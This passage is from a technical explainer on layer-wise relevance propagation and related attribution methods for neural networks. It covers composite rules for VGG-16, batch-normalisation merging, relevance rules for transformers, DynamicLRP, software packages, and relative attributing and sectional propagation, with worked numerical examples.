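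Their central demand is still fair to make of LRP. Under z-plus, the root for A is (0.75, 0.25, 1, 1), while the root for B leaves unit 1 at 3 and lowers units 2 and 3 to 0.6. A and B therefore compare the activations with different states of the layer, and a deep network has a separate comparison for every active unit. When a z-plus map gives a pixel a score of 2, there is no single reference image against which that 2 is measured.

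## Choosing rules for a whole network

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first users of LRP applied a single rule to every layer. By 2019 many researchers had switched to combinations in which the rule changes with depth. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) call such a combination a composite and note that its users had justified it only by looking at the maps.

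### Why one rule for every layer works badly

The rules' weaknesses matter at different depths. LRP-0 maps become noisy in deep networks, while z-plus maps stay smooth but differ less between classes. The difference between classes arises at the top of the network, because all the logits are computed from the same features and only the last layer's weights distinguish them.

Suppose the final layer receives three features: fur with an activation of 4, pointed ears with 1 and a long muzzle with 1. Their weights are 1, −2 and 2 for the dog logit and 1, 2 and −2 for the cat logit, so both logits are 4. LRP-0 gives the ears a relevance of −2 in the dog map and 2 in the cat map, a difference of 4. Z-plus gives them 0 and 1.33, and in both maps it assigns two thirds of the relevance to the fur, which both animals have.

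Z-plus also gives misleading scores when the logit is negative. If the cat logit is −2, propagation starts from a relevance of −2, and z-plus gives every pixel a negative score or zero, even the pixels that supported "cat". LRP-0 avoids this because the minus sign of the relevance cancels the minus sign of the sum in the denominator.

A composite uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the few dense layers, where little noise builds up, and a rule that favours positive contributions in the many convolutional layers below. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show VGG-16 maps for a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. Maps made with a single rule highlighted almost the same areas for both classes, while the composite maps separated the two animals.

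### A recipe for VGG-16

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, give a complete recipe. From the logit down to the pixels, it runs as follows:

| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dense layers | LRP-0 |
| Convolutions above the first | Gamma rule, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.01 near the dense layers to 1.0 near the pixels |
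| Max-pooling layers | Relevance in proportion to squared activations |
| First convolution | Bounded-input rule |

The value of $\gamma$ decreases exponentially with depth. If it does so evenly over the 12 convolutions above the first, each $\gamma$ is about two thirds of the one in the layer below. The gamma rule then doubles the positive weights near the pixels and becomes almost LRP-0 near the dense layers, where it keeps the evidence against the class.

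Suppose a max-pooling block holds the activations 3, 1, 0 and 0 and receives a relevance of 10. An LRP rule that copied the gradient would give all 10 to the first unit. The pooling rule instead divides the relevance in proportion to the squared activations, so the first unit receives 9 and the second receives 1. This reduces the checkerboard pattern that Muzellec and colleagues traced to max-pooling, although the second unit contributed nothing to the output, since the forward pass used only the 3. Average-pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

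Binder and colleagues used their recipe to study how randomizing the weights of the upper layers affects maps. They did not compare it with other recipes, so it shows what experienced users do rather than what works best. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, gamma in the middle and the bounded-input rule near the pixels. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composites use alpha-beta instead of gamma in the convolutions. Sarpong and Commey assign gamma to the upper layers, which is probably a mistake because it reverses both published gamma recipes.

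A user can also choose how far up the network to apply the flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tried three settings on the dog-and-cat photograph. Without the flat rule, the cat map showed the fur pattern. With the flat rule in the lowest three convolutions, the map was coarser, and with the rule in every convolution and pooling layer, it marked only the cat's general location. The network and the logit were the same each time, so the level of detail in an LRP map depends partly on the rules the user chooses.

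### What layered rules gain in measurements

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside a box people had drawn around the object, rather than judging maps by eye. They multiplied this share by the ratio of image size to box size, so that small objects count for more. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the positive relevance, the score is 2. A map with equal scores everywhere gets 1.

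They tested CaffeNet, an older and shallower classifier, on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

| Method | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat rule in the first layer | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |
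| Alpha-beta throughout, $\alpha = 2$ | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| Z-plus throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Equal scores | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LRP-0 performs better than z-plus on CaffeNet but worse on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's drop to depth, since CaffeNet has 13 layers and VGG-16 has 21. This fits the gradient-noise explanation, although the two networks also used different images. PASCAL VOC photographs often show several classes, and z-plus performs worst on such images.

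The composites' lead on ImageNet is less secure than the paper's conclusion suggests. The composite with $\alpha = 1$ beats alpha-beta throughout by only 0.002. Without the weighting for object size, it places 69.0% of its positive relevance inside the box, less than z-plus throughout (69.9%) and guided backpropagation (71.0%). The ImageNet results also list "alpha-beta throughout, $\alpha = 2$" twice, at 1.797 and 1.702. The higher figure probably belongs to the composite with $\alpha = 2$ and no flat rule, which is otherwise missing. If it doesn't, a single-rule method beat the composite with $\alpha = 1$.

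All these figures measure where the relevance falls. They reflect how the network reaches its output only if it relies on the object, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average color. Covering the object lowered the logit more on average, especially for small objects. This makes the measure reasonable for comparing averages over thousands of images, but it provides little evidence about any single map. Sarpong and Commey go beyond these results when they describe composites as more faithful than any single rule, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

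The best $\alpha$ is also unclear. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that $\alpha = 2$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The composite with $\alpha = 2$ ranked first on VGG-16, though that network is also fairly deep.

Sixt and Landgraf object to composites on principle. They say the published reasons for assigning LRP-0, epsilon and gamma to different depths, such as "spurious variations" and "spreading of relevance", are rather vague. They accept that the composite Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested responds to the chosen class, but note that it relies on particular properties of convolutional networks. Someone using a different architecture has to work out a new composite.

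### Merging batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks newer than the original VGG contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel to keep training stable. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored values, so it becomes a fixed linear function with a constant added:

$$y = s\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sigma} + t$$

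Here $u$ is the output of the preceding layer, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and deviation, and $s$ and $t$ are a scale and a shift that training has set. If the preceding layer computes $u = wx + b$, the two steps together are a single linear layer:

$$y = \frac{s\,w}{\sigma}\,x + \frac{s\,(b - \mu)}{\sigma} + t$$

For example, suppose a layer computes $2x + 1$, and batch normalisation then uses a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 4 and a shift of 1. The result is $4(2x + 1 - 3)/2 + 1$, which is $4x - 3$. A single layer with weight 4 and bias −3 can replace both steps without changing the network's outputs.

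The map may still change, because most LRP rules lack implementation invariance. For example, suppose a unit computes $x_1 - x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and batch normalisation multiplies the result, −2, by −1 to give 2. If the two steps stay separate, the normalisation passes a relevance of 2 back to the unit, and z-plus assigns all of it to $x_1$, the unit's only positive contributor. If they are merged, the layer computes $x_2 - x_1$, and z-plus assigns all 2 to $x_2$. The merged version is right, since $x_1$ lowered the result. LRP-0 assigns −1 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$ either way. With a positive scale the signs don't flip, and any difference comes from the relevance that the biases absorb.

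*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) works out the merging for several architectures. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet normalise directly after a convolution, so the formula above is enough. It is not enough when the normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the edge of its input with zeros, because the normalisation never shifted those zeros. In one example, the normalisation adds 1 to every value of a small grid and the convolution sums two-by-two blocks. The added ones contribute 4 in the interior of the output, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners, so the merged layer needs a grid of biases instead of one number.

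DenseNet, an architecture in which each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks, puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU so that the normalisation can merge with the convolution. To keep the output the same, the ReLU's threshold has to change. In the earlier example, the normalisation turns $u$ into $2u - 5$, which is zero at $u = 2.5$, so raising every value below 2.5 to 2.5 and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then applying the ReLU. For channels with a negative scale, values above the threshold are lowered to it instead. The paper's formula for that case appears to have a wrong sign, so it is worth checking an implementation's outputs against those of the original network.

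The researchers then compared maps before and after merging on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table shows the results for a composite that uses the epsilon rule in dense layers and the z-plus rule in convolutional layers. Faithfulness here is the average drop in the network's output as the researchers blur regions in the order the map ranks them. Localisation is the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box.

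| Network | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Localisation before | Localisation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Merging improved localisation in all four networks and faithfulness in three. DenseNet also gained the most in stability. The average change in its maps under small changes to the image fell from 0.63 to 0.19, while it rose slightly for the other three networks. With z-plus in every layer, DenseNet's faithfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.31.

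The main exception was alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ on EfficientNet-B0, where merging lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 and localisation from 0.79 to 0.73. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite does not suit EfficientNets. They may be right, but before merging the composite scored as well as the other one on faithfulness and better on localisation, so the network alone can't explain the drop.

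They also tested a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, using the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, which marks the objects needed for each answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had already tested merging as one of several options. In the newer experiment, merging raised the share of relevance on the right objects from 0.75 to 0.83 for simple questions and from 0.79 to 0.86 for complex ones, while faithfulness hardly changed.

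Merging takes little compute and doesn't change the network's outputs, so it is a sensible default. It usually improves the attribution maps modestly, but users still have to check this for each architecture and rule.

### Searching for the best settings

Since the recipes don't specify a value for $\gamma$, Pahde and colleagues searched for good ones. They took a VGG-13 with batch normalisation and divided its layers into four groups: low, middle and high convolutions, and the dense layers. Each group could take a $\gamma$ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. They scored all 2,592 combinations, counting those with and without merging, on five kinds of measure.

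High values of $\gamma$ in the lowest convolutions improved faithfulness, localisation and sparseness by removing noise. The recipe of Binder and colleagues likewise uses its largest $\gamma$ near the pixels. Stability under small changes to the image depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the low convolutions. Changing $\gamma$ in the dense layers had the most effect on how much a map varied with the explained class, which is consistent with the example of the ears and the muzzle.

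The best combination in the search depended on the measure, and the winning maps looked different from one another. Merging also changed which $\gamma$ was most faithful in the low convolutions. So someone who tunes $\gamma$ first has to decide what makes a map good. Tuning for localisation is particularly risky in debugging, because it can hide a network's reliance on the background.

### Skip connections and gates

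LRP can treat the addition at the end of a ResNet block as a layer with two inputs, the skip connection and the output of the convolutions, each with a weight of 1. If the skip connection carries 3, the convolutions output 1 and the sum has a relevance of 4, then the skip connection receives a relevance of 3 and the convolutions receive 1. If the convolutions output −1 instead, and the sum and its relevance are both 2, LRP-0 gives 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the convolutions, while z-plus gives 2 to the skip connection and nothing to the convolutions.

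Applying LRP rules to additions is difficult mostly for practical reasons. LRP software tends to attach its rules to named layers, but many implementations write the addition as a line of code between layers. For ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet, Pahde and colleagues had to add a step so that the software could detect these additions.

EfficientNet also multiplies each channel by a gate, a number it computes from the whole image to strengthen or weaken that channel. Pahde and colleagues assign all the relevance of this product to the channel and none to the gate. Their rule keeps the total relevance constant, but the map can no longer show what determined the gate's value. The same problem occurs in every transformer layer.

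### Why attention breaks conservation

A transformer works on tokens, which are image patches or pieces of words. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the layer's output for a token is the weighted sum of all the values.

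A convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. For such a product, gradient times input assigns the full result to each factor. In 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient with respect to the 2 is 3, so the 2 receives 6. The 3 also receives 6, which makes the total 12 instead of 6. If every layer contains such a product, the total can double at each layer.

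Halving each credit restores the total, with 3 for each factor. This is the rule that AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) applies to the products in attention. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give its form for the product of attention weights $A$ and values $V$, whose result is the output $O$:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

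Here $j$ is the token that receives information, $i$ is the token that supplies it, and $p$ runs over the numbers in a value. Apart from the 2 and the missing sign term, this is the epsilon rule. The relevance of a value has the same form, but the sum runs over the receiving tokens $j$.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) also rescales the relevance of the two factors so that their total equals the relevance that arrived. For 2 times 3, this again gives 3 and 3. The method builds its map from the relevance of each layer's attention weights instead of carrying relevance all the way to the pixels. It multiplies this relevance by the weights' gradient for the chosen class and discards negative results. It then averages over the layer's parallel attention units (its heads), adds the identity matrix to account for the skip connection and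 multiplies the matrices across layers. The map therefore has one score per patch. The gradient makes it specific to a class, an idea Gur and Wolf had also used in AGF.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all 6 go to the value and none to the weight. This is the same choice as with EfficientNet's gates, and it makes the method easy to program because a user only has to tell the software to ignore the weights when it computes gradients.

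### The softmax

The two treatments differ in how they handle the scores that softmax turns into attention weights. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The two tokens' values are 4 and 8, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5, and its relevance is also 5.

With constant attention weights, the values receive 3 and 2 and the calculation is complete. With halving, the values receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights. The weights' share of 2.5 now has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion for this. For a score $x_i$ with attention weight $s_i$, the expansion gives

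$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

The first score receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), which is −0.41. The second receives 0 because the score is 0. The first result is negative because a higher first score would shift attention from the value of 8 to the value of 4 and lower the output. Treating the attention weights as constant leaves out this effect.

However, relevance is not conserved, since 2.5 entered the softmax and −0.41 came out. The constant term of the Taylor expansion accounts for the other 2.91, much as biases absorb relevance in an ordinary layer. The result also depends partly on a constant that has no effect on the network. Adding 1 to both scores changes the relevances to −0.79 and 0.38 but leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged.

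Whether to treat attention weights as constants or propagate relevance through the softmax depends on what the user wants to know. If a language model copies a name from earlier in a text, a method with constant weights traces the output back to that name. The words that made the model attend to the name acted through the queries and keys, and only a method that propagates through the softmax can assign them relevance for that effect.

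### Layer normalisation

Transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current token's activations. Both change with the input, so the step cannot be merged into a fixed linear layer.

Gradient times input fails on layer normalisation. Doubling all the numbers of a token also doubles their mean and standard deviation, so the normalised result stays the same. The scores therefore sum to zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For instance, a token with the numbers 1 and 3 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation gives −1 and 1. With only two numbers, a small change to either leaves this result the same, so both gradients are zero and all the relevance is lost.

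Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, as they do with attention weights. The second result is then half of the second number minus half of the first, or 1.5 − 0.5. If that result has a relevance of 1, the second number receives 1.5 and the first −0.5, which restores the total. AttnLRP uses a simpler rule that passes each number's relevance straight through, so the second number receives 1 and the first receives 0. Both rules conserve relevance, so conservation can't settle whether a number that only raised the mean should get a negative score.

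### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so transformers add information about position. In the simplest design, the network adds a list of numbers representing the position to the list representing the token. If the token contributes 2, the position contributes 1, and their sum has a relevance of 3, then the position's share is 1, and a map that shows only the token's share omits a third of the relevance.

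Bakish and colleagues proposed PA-LRP in *Revisiting LRP* (2025). It treats each input as a word paired with a position and keeps the relevance of both. Many current language models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Position then enters at every attention layer instead of once at the start, so PA-LRP has to collect position's relevance layer by layer. Including this relevance matters most where a model relies on word order, and less to a user who only wants to know which words were relevant.

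### Rules for operations instead of layers

Each new architecture brings new kinds of layers, and someone has to write rules for them. Lee and Millan Arias try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to elementary operations such as addition or matrix multiplication. To compute gradients, deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph, which shows which operation feeds which. DynamicLRP goes backwards through the same graph and passes on relevance instead of gradients.

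The graph lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs. A rule needs the values of $a$ and $b$ to divide the relevance of $a + b$, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum is 1 for both terms whatever their values. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, called a Promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches operations whose values were stored. It uses these to recompute $a$ and $b$, divides the relevance and carries the result down the path it has already searched. This takes longer than an ordinary backward pass, but by no more than a constant factor as networks grow.

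For addition, the paper divides relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_{a+b}$$

The denominator is close to zero only when both terms are, which keeps the scores stable. However, the rule can give positive credit to a term that lowers the sum. If a skip connection carries 3 and the convolutions add −1, the rule splits a relevance of 2 into 1.5 for the skip connection and 0.5 for the convolutions. The absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues used as a counterexample has the same weakness. In 2024, Vukadin and colleagues also built a variant of LRP on absolute magnitudes and applied it to vision transformers. With such methods, the sign of a score may not reliably indicate evidence for or against the class.

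For DynamicLRP, Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 kinds of operation and checked them against 15 models for images, text and sound, including ResNet-50, Llama 3.2 and Whisper. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs. This coverage doesn't measure the quality of the attribution maps, which the researchers tested on four models.

The test for images replaces pixels or patches with those from a blurred copy of the image, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the network's output, and higher is better.

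| Method | Vision transformer | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | not tested |
| LRP in the Zennit package | not tested | 1.69 |
| SmoothGrad | not tested | 1.50 |
| Raw gradient | not tested | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | not tested |
| Gradient times input | −0.003 | not tested |
| Random order | −0.023 | −0.002 |

On the vision transformer, gradient times input did hardly better than a random order. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, was only slightly better. Both LRP methods did far better. DynamicLRP used $\gamma = 0.001$ in the transformer's linear layers, which is almost LRP-0, so the advantage probably comes from the special treatment of attention and normalisation and from the first convolution, where $\gamma$ was 130. But these results don't test the softmax formula, because the experiment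 followed AttnLRP's settings for vision transformers, which send relevance only through the final product with the values and skip the softmax. This is close to treating the attention weights as constant, as Ali and colleagues do.

DynamicLRP's lead on VGG-16 is small and depends on which pixels are removed first. When the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first, SmoothGrad caused the largest drop, at 2.87, compared with 2.72 for Zennit and 2.65 for DynamicLRP. DynamicLRP scored best overall because it was better at finding pixels the network did not need. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which of the two image collections was used with which network. A later section covers the general weaknesses of such tests.

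For text, Lee and Millan Arias used two models that answer a question by marking a passage in a document. The token with the highest relevance lay inside the marked passage in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large, and inside the correct answer in 93.7% and 95.1%. The AttnLRP software had reached 94% in its developers' own test. This task is fairly easy for an attribution method because the model produces its score for the start of the answer at the starting token itself, and skip connections can carry much of the relevance straight down to that token. A high percentage doesn't show that the map finds the words elsewhere in the document that led the model to the answer.

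### Software

Few users program these rules themselves. The packages differ mainly in how much work they leave for a new architecture.

| Package | Works with | What it automates |
|---|---|---|
| LRP Toolbox | Caffe | LRP rules for older convolutional networks |
| iNNvestigate | Keras and TensorFlow | LRP variants and other attribution methods |
| Captum | PyTorch | LRP among many other methods |
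| Zennit | PyTorch | Choice of rules by layer type, merging of batch normalisation, handling of skip connections |
| LxT | PyTorch, built on Zennit | AttnLRP's rules for a fixed list of transformers |
| DynamicLRP | PyTorch | Rules for single operations, without changes to the model |

Lee and Millan Arias consider Zennit the most flexible of the established packages. It comes with ready-made composites and replaces the gradient calculation with relevance propagation by attaching code to each layer. Its developers found LRP hard to customise in Captum and iNNvestigate. A network with unfamiliar layers still needs new code in Zennit, for both the rules and any merging.

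LxT supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Each needs its own modified copy of the model's code, in which LRP rules replace the usual calculations for attention, normalisation and activation functions. DynamicLRP avoids such copies but has to keep the whole computation graph in memory. On the vision transformer, it used more memory than AttnLRP (1.6 gigabytes compared with 0.96) but was faster (9.7 images per second compared with 6.0). On VGG-16, it was slower than Zennit (22 images per second compared with 29) and again used more memory.

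## Relative attributing propagation

Composites of LRP rules keep negative contributions near the output and reduce their weight in the convolutional layers. Relative attributing propagation (RAP) keeps them in every layer but treats them as influence rather than as evidence against the class. A unit that strongly lowers the values of the units above it therefore scores high, much like one that strongly raises them.

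### The complaint about cancelling scores

Nam and colleagues start from a problem with the alpha-beta rule. They computed two maps for a photograph of a dog, one passing relevance only through positive contributions and the other only through negative ones, and both highlighted the same parts of the dog. A very active unit usually has both positive and negative weights to the layer above, so it receives a large share either way. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the rule subtracts one map from the other, and much of the relevance on the dog cancels. This leaves a mixture of neighboring red and blue pixels, whose signs depend on which of two large numbers was larger.

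Unit 1 of the example layer is such a case. It contributes 3 to A and −3 to B. LRP-0 gives it 3 and −3, and alpha-beta gives it 4.5 and −2. Nam and colleagues use a similar toy network and argue that the unit's relevance should clearly be high because it strongly affects the activations of the layer above.

RAP gives unit 1 a high score because it measures the unit's influence on the next layer. That score is right if the user wants to know this influence, but a user who wants to know the unit's effect on the output needs a score of zero, because removing the unit would leave the output unchanged.

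### Replacing scores with their absolute values

RAP begins in the layer just below the logits, where each unit's score is its contribution to the chosen logit, scaled so that the scores also cover the bias. The published formula multiplies the contributions by $(R_j + b_j)/R_j$, which is exact if $R_j$ is the sum before the bias is added. For example, if the contributions total 5 and the bias is 1, the factor is 6/5 and the scores add up to the logit of 6. If $R_j$ is the logit itself, as the paper's definition suggests, the factor is 7/6 and the scores add up to about 5.83.

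RAP then replaces every score with its absolute value and rescales the results to the old total:

$$R'_i = |R_i|\, \frac{\sum_{i'} R_{i'}}{\sum_{i'} |R_{i'}|}$$

For example, scores of 4, −1 and 2 sum to 5, and their absolute values sum to 7. Multiplying the absolute values by 5/7 gives 2.86, 0.71 and 1.43. RAP does this conversion only once, then propagates the result through every layer below.

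The step merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. In the earlier dog and cat example, fur, ears and muzzle contribute 4, −2 and 2 to the dog logit and 4, 2 and −2 to the cat logit. RAP turns both sets of scores into 2, 1 and 1. Propagation through the lower layers does not otherwise depend on the class, so the two maps would be identical. In a trained network, the weights for two classes differ in size as well as sign, so the maps can differ somewhat. A later section covers how much they differ.

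When the logit is negative, the rescaling gives the most influential unit the lowest score. For example, scores of −4, 1 and −2 sum to −5, so RAP turns them into −2.86, −0.71 and −1.43. The remaining steps are all linear in relevance, so the whole map swaps red and blue. This matters for classifiers that look for several objects at once, because an absent class usually has a negative logit. Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, describe this reversal as a general problem of propagation rules.

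### Sharing relevance and subtracting the surplus

In each layer below, RAP divides a unit's relevance among its positive contributors exactly as z-plus does. It also gives the negative contributors something, in an amount that depends on how much of the unit's input was negative:

$$\nu_j = R_j\, \frac{\sum_i |z_{ij}^-|}{\sum_i \left(|z_{ij}^+| + |z_{ij}^-|\right)}$$

$$\bar{R}_i = \sum_j \left(\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j + \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\, \nu_j\right)$$

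The absolute values in the denominator of $\nu_j$ prevent the very large scores that LRP-0 gives when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 10 and −9, the negative contributor receives 9/19 of the unit's relevance.

The positive contributors have already received all of $R_j$, so the layer now holds too much relevance. RAP takes the surplus back by subtracting the same amount from every active unit:

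$$R_i = \bar{R}_i - \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_j \nu_j$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the number of units in the lower layer with a non-zero activation. Inactive units keep a score of zero.

In the example layer, A has a relevance of 3 and contributions of (3, 1, −1, 0). Negative contributions make up one fifth of the total absolute size, so $\nu$ is 0.6. B has a relevance of 2 and contributions of (−3, 2, 3, 0). Its negative share is three eighths, so $\nu$ is 0.75. Together these give a surplus of 1.35, and each of the four active units loses 0.3375.

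| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A, for positive contributions | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| From A, for negative contributions | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| From B, for positive contributions | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| From B, for negative contributions | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Before the shift | 3 | 1.55 | 1.8 | 0 | 6.35 |
| After the shift | 2.66 | 1.21 | 1.46 | −0.34 | 5 |

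Unit 1 ranks first, as Nam and colleagues wanted. Unit 3 now ranks above unit 2, which scored higher under z-plus, because RAP also assigns relevance to unit 3 for lowering A. The total is still 5, so RAP satisfies conservation.

The sign of a contribution has some effect in Nam and colleagues' formula, although they say that only the amount matters. A contribution of 1 to A receives a relevance of 0.75, while a contribution of −1 receives 0.6. For B, the rates are 0.4 and 0.25. In any active unit without a bias, the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, so a negative contribution receives between half and all of the relevance that a positive one of the same size would receive.

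Subtracting the same amount from all active units leaves their order unchanged. RAP was designed to rank units clearly from most to least influential, and it does. Large contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel, so a unit that contributes strongly can't appear irrelevant.

### What a negative score means

Unit 4 affects neither A nor B but still scores −0.34, which violates the dummy axiom. An inactive unit in the same layer would score 0 and rank above unit 4, although neither contributes anything. Unit 3 receives a positive score for lowering A. A negative RAP score therefore means that a unit was active but had little influence, not that it was evidence against the class.

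The cutoff between red and blue also changes from layer to layer. If a layer's weights are all positive, there is no surplus to subtract, and even the weakest unit keeps a score of zero or more. Larger negative contributions increase the surplus and push more units below zero. If the upper layer has no negative scores and no biases, the surplus stays below half the layer's total relevance. In the example, a unit turns negative if it scored less than 0.3375 before the shift, while the average score per active unit after the shift is 1.25. The order of two units is therefore more informative than their signs.

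The RAP paper divides the surplus by the number of units with a non-zero activation, but Gur and colleagues write that RAP divides it by the number with a non-zero propagated score. Only three units in the example have a non-zero propagated score, so each would lose 0.45 under the second version. If the shift applies only to those three, the result is (2.55, 1.1, 1.35, 0), which leaves unit 4 at zero. Programs that follow different papers could therefore color the same unit differently, so it is worth checking which version a program uses.

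The same formula propagates negative scores downwards. Suppose two units in the next layer down feed unit 4, with contributions of 2 and −1. The positive contributor receives the full −0.34, and the negative contributor receives a third of it, −0.11. Both lose relevance because they fed a unit that turned out not to matter. Over many layers, this lowers the scores of units that mostly feed unimportant units, and the red and blue regions gradually separate on the way to the pixels. Nam and colleagues show this for the intermediate layers of VGG-16.

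The paper on relative attributing propagation judges the blue (negative) areas of a map by whether they cover the parts of the image unrelated to the predicted object. It reports that most maps looked satisfactory in a visual check of the ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2012 validation images. But this check assumes that the network ignores the background, so a map that hides the network's reliance on a background feature, such as a lawn, would pass.

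### From the first layer to the pixels

For the last step, RAP uses the bounded-input rule, with the image's lowest and highest values as the bounds, and does not shift the scores again. Each unit's shares under this rule have the same sign as the unit's relevance, so a pixel turns blue if its units in the first layer mostly ranked low. In the earlier example of a black and a white pixel, a relevance of −3 instead of 3 would give them −1.2 and −1.8.

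The implementation shown in OpenXAI Project's *RAP*, a documentation page for the PnPXAI package, can make these maps harder to read in two ways. Its function accepts target labels but ignores them and starts from the class with the highest output. Someone who asks for an explanation of "cat" when the network's highest output is for "dog" gets the map for "dog" without a warning. The display code also divides positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative score. On the example layer, it would draw unit 4's −0.34 as strongly as unit 1's 2.66.

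### Relative sectional propagation

Nam, Choi and Lee, who helped develop RAP, acknowledge in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (2020) that its maps do not distinguish between the classes a network predicts. They attribute this to the most active units, which receive most of the relevance whichever class is the starting point. Their remedy, relative sectional propagation (RSP), begins in the last convolutional layer with scores that already compare classes.

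For each class, RSP multiplies a unit's activation by the average gradient of that class's logit over the unit's channel, as Grad-CAM does, but it does not add up the channels. It sets negative results to zero and scales the largest to 1. Write $G_i^{(t)}$ for the score of unit $i$ for the target class and $G_i^{(h)}$ for its score for each of the $n$ other predicted classes, which the paper calls hostile. The starting score is

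$$F_i = n\, G_i^{(t)} - \sum_h G_i^{(h)}$$

Suppose the target is "dog" and "cat" is the only hostile class. A fur unit that scores 0.8 for both gets 0. A muzzle unit that scores 0.6 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" gets 0.6, and an ear unit that scores 0 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat" gets −0.5. Here a minus sign does mean that the unit belongs to another class. If the network predicts only one class, $n$ is zero and the formula as printed gives zero everywhere, so these images need separate treatment. A second version of RSP avoids this by treating all classes other than the target as hostile.

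RSP next removes conflicting scores. At each position, it adds up the scores of all channels and sets to zero any score whose sign differs from that of the sum. If three channels have scores of −3, −1 and 1, the sum is −3, and the 1 becomes 0. Without this step, a region that belongs to a hostile class would still contain some very active units with positive scores, and their relevance would cancel the negative relevance around them as it propagates toward the input. In a ResNet-50 example of this problem, a dog that should have had negative relevance faded, and the corners of the image stood out instead.

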